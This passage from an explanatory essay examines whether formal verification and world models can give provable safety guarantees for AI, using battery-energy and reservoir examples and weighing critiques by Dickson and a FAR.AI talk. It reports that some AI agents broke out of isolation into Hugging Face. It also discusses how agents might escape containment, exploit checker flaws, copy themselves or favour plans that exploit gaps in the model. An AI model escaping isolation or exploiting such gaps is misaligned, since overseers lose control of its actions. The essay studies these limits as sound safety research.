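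In 2024 the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, launched a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI to develop these components and try them on practical problems. Progress since then has been uneven. The 2024 paper described writing proofs as a very heavy burden, even for simple properties of software, and expressed hope that AI would take over much of the work. By October 2026 Claude was doing much of this work for 123 libraries. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a company that verifies software, report in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Engineers can write adequate world models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving systems, where they know or control the surroundings. Nobody has such a model for an AI system that talks to the public or trades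 in the world economy.

### A battery that holds one kilowatt-hour

All such guarantees are open to the objection that a proof covers only the states in its world model, and an inventive agent may create others. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that powerful AI will probably create unprecedented situations, and their definition requires the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification.

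A simple physical guarantee shows what is at stake. Suppose an AI system controls a device whose only source of energy is a battery holding 1 kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt is 1,000 joules per second and an hour has 3,600 seconds, so the battery holds 3.6 million joules, or 3.6 megajoules. That is enough to warm 86 liters of water by 10°C. Because energy is conserved, for every plan π that the system could follow,

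energy released under π ≤ 3.6 MJ + energy gained from elsewhere under π.

If the last term is zero, the device can't release more than 3.6 megajoules under any plan, and we can know this without listing the plans.

But the system may find a plan that makes the last term larger. If the device can reach a wall socket that supplies 3 kilowatts, it gains another 3.6 megajoules every 20 minutes. Energy is still conserved, but the bound of 3.6 megajoules holds only under the shielding condition that the device has no other source of energy. The engineers have to establish this condition by examining the device and its surroundings, because they can't derive it from physics.

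Another source of energy may be inside the device. A lithium-ion battery that catches fire can give off several times as much heat as the electrical energy it stores, because its materials burn as well. An engineer who counts only the battery's stored electricity could cut the device off from every socket and still set the bound too low.

The device may also set off a release of much more energy than it supplies. A spark with a tiny fraction of a joule can ignite a liter of gasoline, which holds about nine times as much energy as the battery. The device itself would still have released less than 3.6 megajoules, so the engineers would need a different specification to rule out the fire.

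### Making the model too wide on purpose

One response is to let the world model include more than anyone expects to happen. Engineers who aren't sure that 3 meters is the most the reservoir can rise in a day could assume 5. The interlock would then have to lower the water by at least w − 5 meters a day. The guarantee would cover worse storms and water from any other source within the limit, such as another dam that an operator opens upstream. The engineers don't have to think of that operator, because r counts all incoming water, whatever its source.

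Under the wider model, the village can keep less water. In dry weather, the reservoir has to be lowered to 5 meters, while the first interlock lets it stay at 7. If the engineers allow for 6 meters of inflow a day, they can no longer guarantee anything, because the gates can release only 5. If every day brought the maximum inflow, which the model allows, the water would eventually pass 10 meters from any starting level. The engineers could recover a guarantee by assuming that two such days never come in a row, but it would again depend on a claim about the weather.

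Dalrymple and colleagues propose the same approach for people, whose behavior nobody can model both accurately and understandably. The model would contain a set of things a person might do, rather than a prediction, and the verifier would check all of them. This works well when the harm doesn't depend much on what people choose. But if the set is very wide, every answer a chatbot gives counts as dangerous, because someone could misuse almost any information. If engineers narrow the set to ordinary behavior, the guarantee fails when the chatbot persuades somebody to do something extraordinary.

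A safety guarantee can fail even if its model allows for a wide range of conditions, because the model may leave out the kind of failure that occurs. For example, a guarantee that a dam will protect a village may allow for more water than expected but not for a crack in the dam.

### Several models at once

Engineers can also use a set M of models that describe the world differently, and accept a plan only if it is safe in all of them. The formula for the reservoir then begins with "∀m ∈ M", and the next level depends on the model m. In one model the dam is sound, while in another, water seeps under the foundations and weakens them if the level stays above 8 meters for a week. A plan that is safe in both models will keep the village dry whichever of them is correct.

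As with the bound that Bengio and colleagues proved, the drawback is that the most pessimistic model in the set determines what the system may do. The guarantee also still requires one of the models to be true.

Adding models helps less if they all leave out the same thing. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that two safety components with the same small failure rate have a far lower combined rate if their failures are independent. Suppose each of five models has a 10% chance of omitting some danger. If the omissions were independent, all five models would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if the models were written by five engineers trained from the same textbook, the chance that all five miss it could be close to 10%. An invention that uses an effect nobody knows about would be missing from all of them.

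### Limits from physics

Conservation of energy holds even for devices nobody has thought of, so a guarantee based on it doesn't require a list of possible inventions. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an ambitious version of this idea, in which every simplified model comes with a proof that it is faithful to the basic laws of physics. They think current theories are accurate enough for this wherever AI systems now operate, because effects such as quantum gravity make no practical difference there. The specification would also require the system to stay within the conditions where those theories are known to be accurate.

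Physical limits are safest when they are very loose. Suppose the battery-powered device weighs 10 kilograms. The engineers could choose among several limits on the energy it might release, depending on how much they are willing to assume.

| What the engineers assume | Most energy the device could release |
| --- | --- |
| It has only the battery's electricity | 3.6 MJ |
| Its materials may also burn, giving at most as much heat per kilogram as hydrogen | About 1,420 MJ |
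| Nothing, except that it gains no energy or matter from outside | About 900 billion MJ |

The last figure comes from Einstein's formula E = mc² and is the energy the device would release if all its mass were converted to energy. No invention inside the case could exceed that limit, but it equals more than 200 million tons of TNT, which is too high to be useful to a safety inspector. To get a useful limit, the engineers have to rule out nuclear reactions and then fire, and for each step they need to know what the device contains.

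Physics limits quantities such as energy, which may have little to do with the harm in question. An agent can send many thousands of emails on a kilowatt-hour, and the laws of physics don't limit what those emails persuade people to do.

### Sciences without a complete set of rules

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, argues that supporters of guaranteed safety have underestimated how much the physical world differs from software. Physics, chemistry and biology are complex, and none has anything close to a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, Dickson argues, it would be very hard to collect data on the starting conditions that is accurate enough to prove strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson finds it puzzling that leading AI safety researchers have mostly dismissed them.

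Supporters of formal methods reply that AI is rapidly making proofs easier to produce and turning informal knowledge into formal statements. The software proofs of 2026 support the first claim. But Dickson's main concern is about rules and data, and faster proving doesn't provide measurements of the inside of a cell. Proofs about software are possible partly because people designed the processor and wrote down how it should work.

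The objection about starting conditions is weaker, because a guarantee often needs only a range rather than an accurate measurement. The reservoir proof needs only an upper limit on inflow, and hydrologists are much better at supplying such limits than at forecasting each storm. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that a world model can be incomplete, as long as it has enough detail for the specification in question.

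No comparable limit exists for many biological effects. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, estimates that a proof covering biological harm would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. That figure is obviously rhetorical, and AI could greatly shorten the time. But the talk gives a good example of how much is still unknown. Biologists recently found that some of the RNA in the human gut assembles itself into rectangles, and they have little idea what it does.

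Dalrymple and colleagues also answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, so the world must be predictable enough for somebody to build a sufficiently accurate model. This doesn't follow, because an AI system could have an excellent model of only the route its plan takes, while a guarantee needs a model that covers every route. The system may also have knowledge that its verifiers lack.

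Their better answer is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least states them openly. An inspector who reads "no other source of energy" can look for one, but would learn much less from hearing that the device had passed a thousand tests. Still, a stated assumption can be false, and some necessary assumptions may be missing because nobody has thought of them.

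### Giving the agent less to work with

Engineers can also change the agent's situation until a modest world model is enough to support a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest AI hardware that works only in a certain place, stops after a set time, or can be shut down remotely. Tamper-proof sensors could detect interference and erase the secret keys the hardware needs to run. The researchers also suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot produce certain pathogens. Such a guarantee would be valuable, but it would cover only the sequences that match its definition, so a designer could get around it by finding a different sequence with the same effect.

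The most restricted agent they describe interacts only with a proof checker. It submits mathematical proofs, and the checker adds the correct ones to a library. If people see only whether a proof passed, the agent can send them only two messages, "correct" and "incorrect", and people can consider the effects of both beforehand. The agent might still find proofs that nobody expected, but its inventiveness is confined to mathematics as long as it has no other way to affect the world, such as through a flaw in the checker. Engineers have to verify that condition too. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

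A time limit helps because errors in the world model have fewer chances to matter. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a proved guarantee over n steps will hold in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n.

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. The guarantee is therefore much better for an agent that runs briefly between inspections than for one that runs all year.

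This calculation is valid only if the limit on ε holds for the plans the agent actually chooses. Suppose one approved plan in a thousand is dangerous because of a gap in the model. An agent picking among approved plans at random would choose a dangerous one 0.1% of the time. But dangerous plans may look unusually good, because the model leaves out what is wrong with them. If the agent is 50 times as likely to choose any given dangerous plan as any given safe one, the risk rises to nearly 5% per choice, and the chance of making 100 choices safely falls from about 90% to below 1%.

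Switching off the agent also doesn't undo what it has already started. If it has copied itself elsewhere or released a new organism, the effects can continue long after its hardware has stopped. The time limit works best where the agent can't create anything that lasts.

Restrictions also make an agent less useful, often in the areas where people want it to be inventive. A reservoir controller can do its job with a few gates and no internet connection, so restricting it barely reduces its usefulness. But a system that searches for new medicines has to propose molecules whose effects nobody yet knows. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to build verified software but rejects this as a substitute for making generally capable AI safe, partly because developers who limited themselves to such tools would lose out to competitors who didn't.
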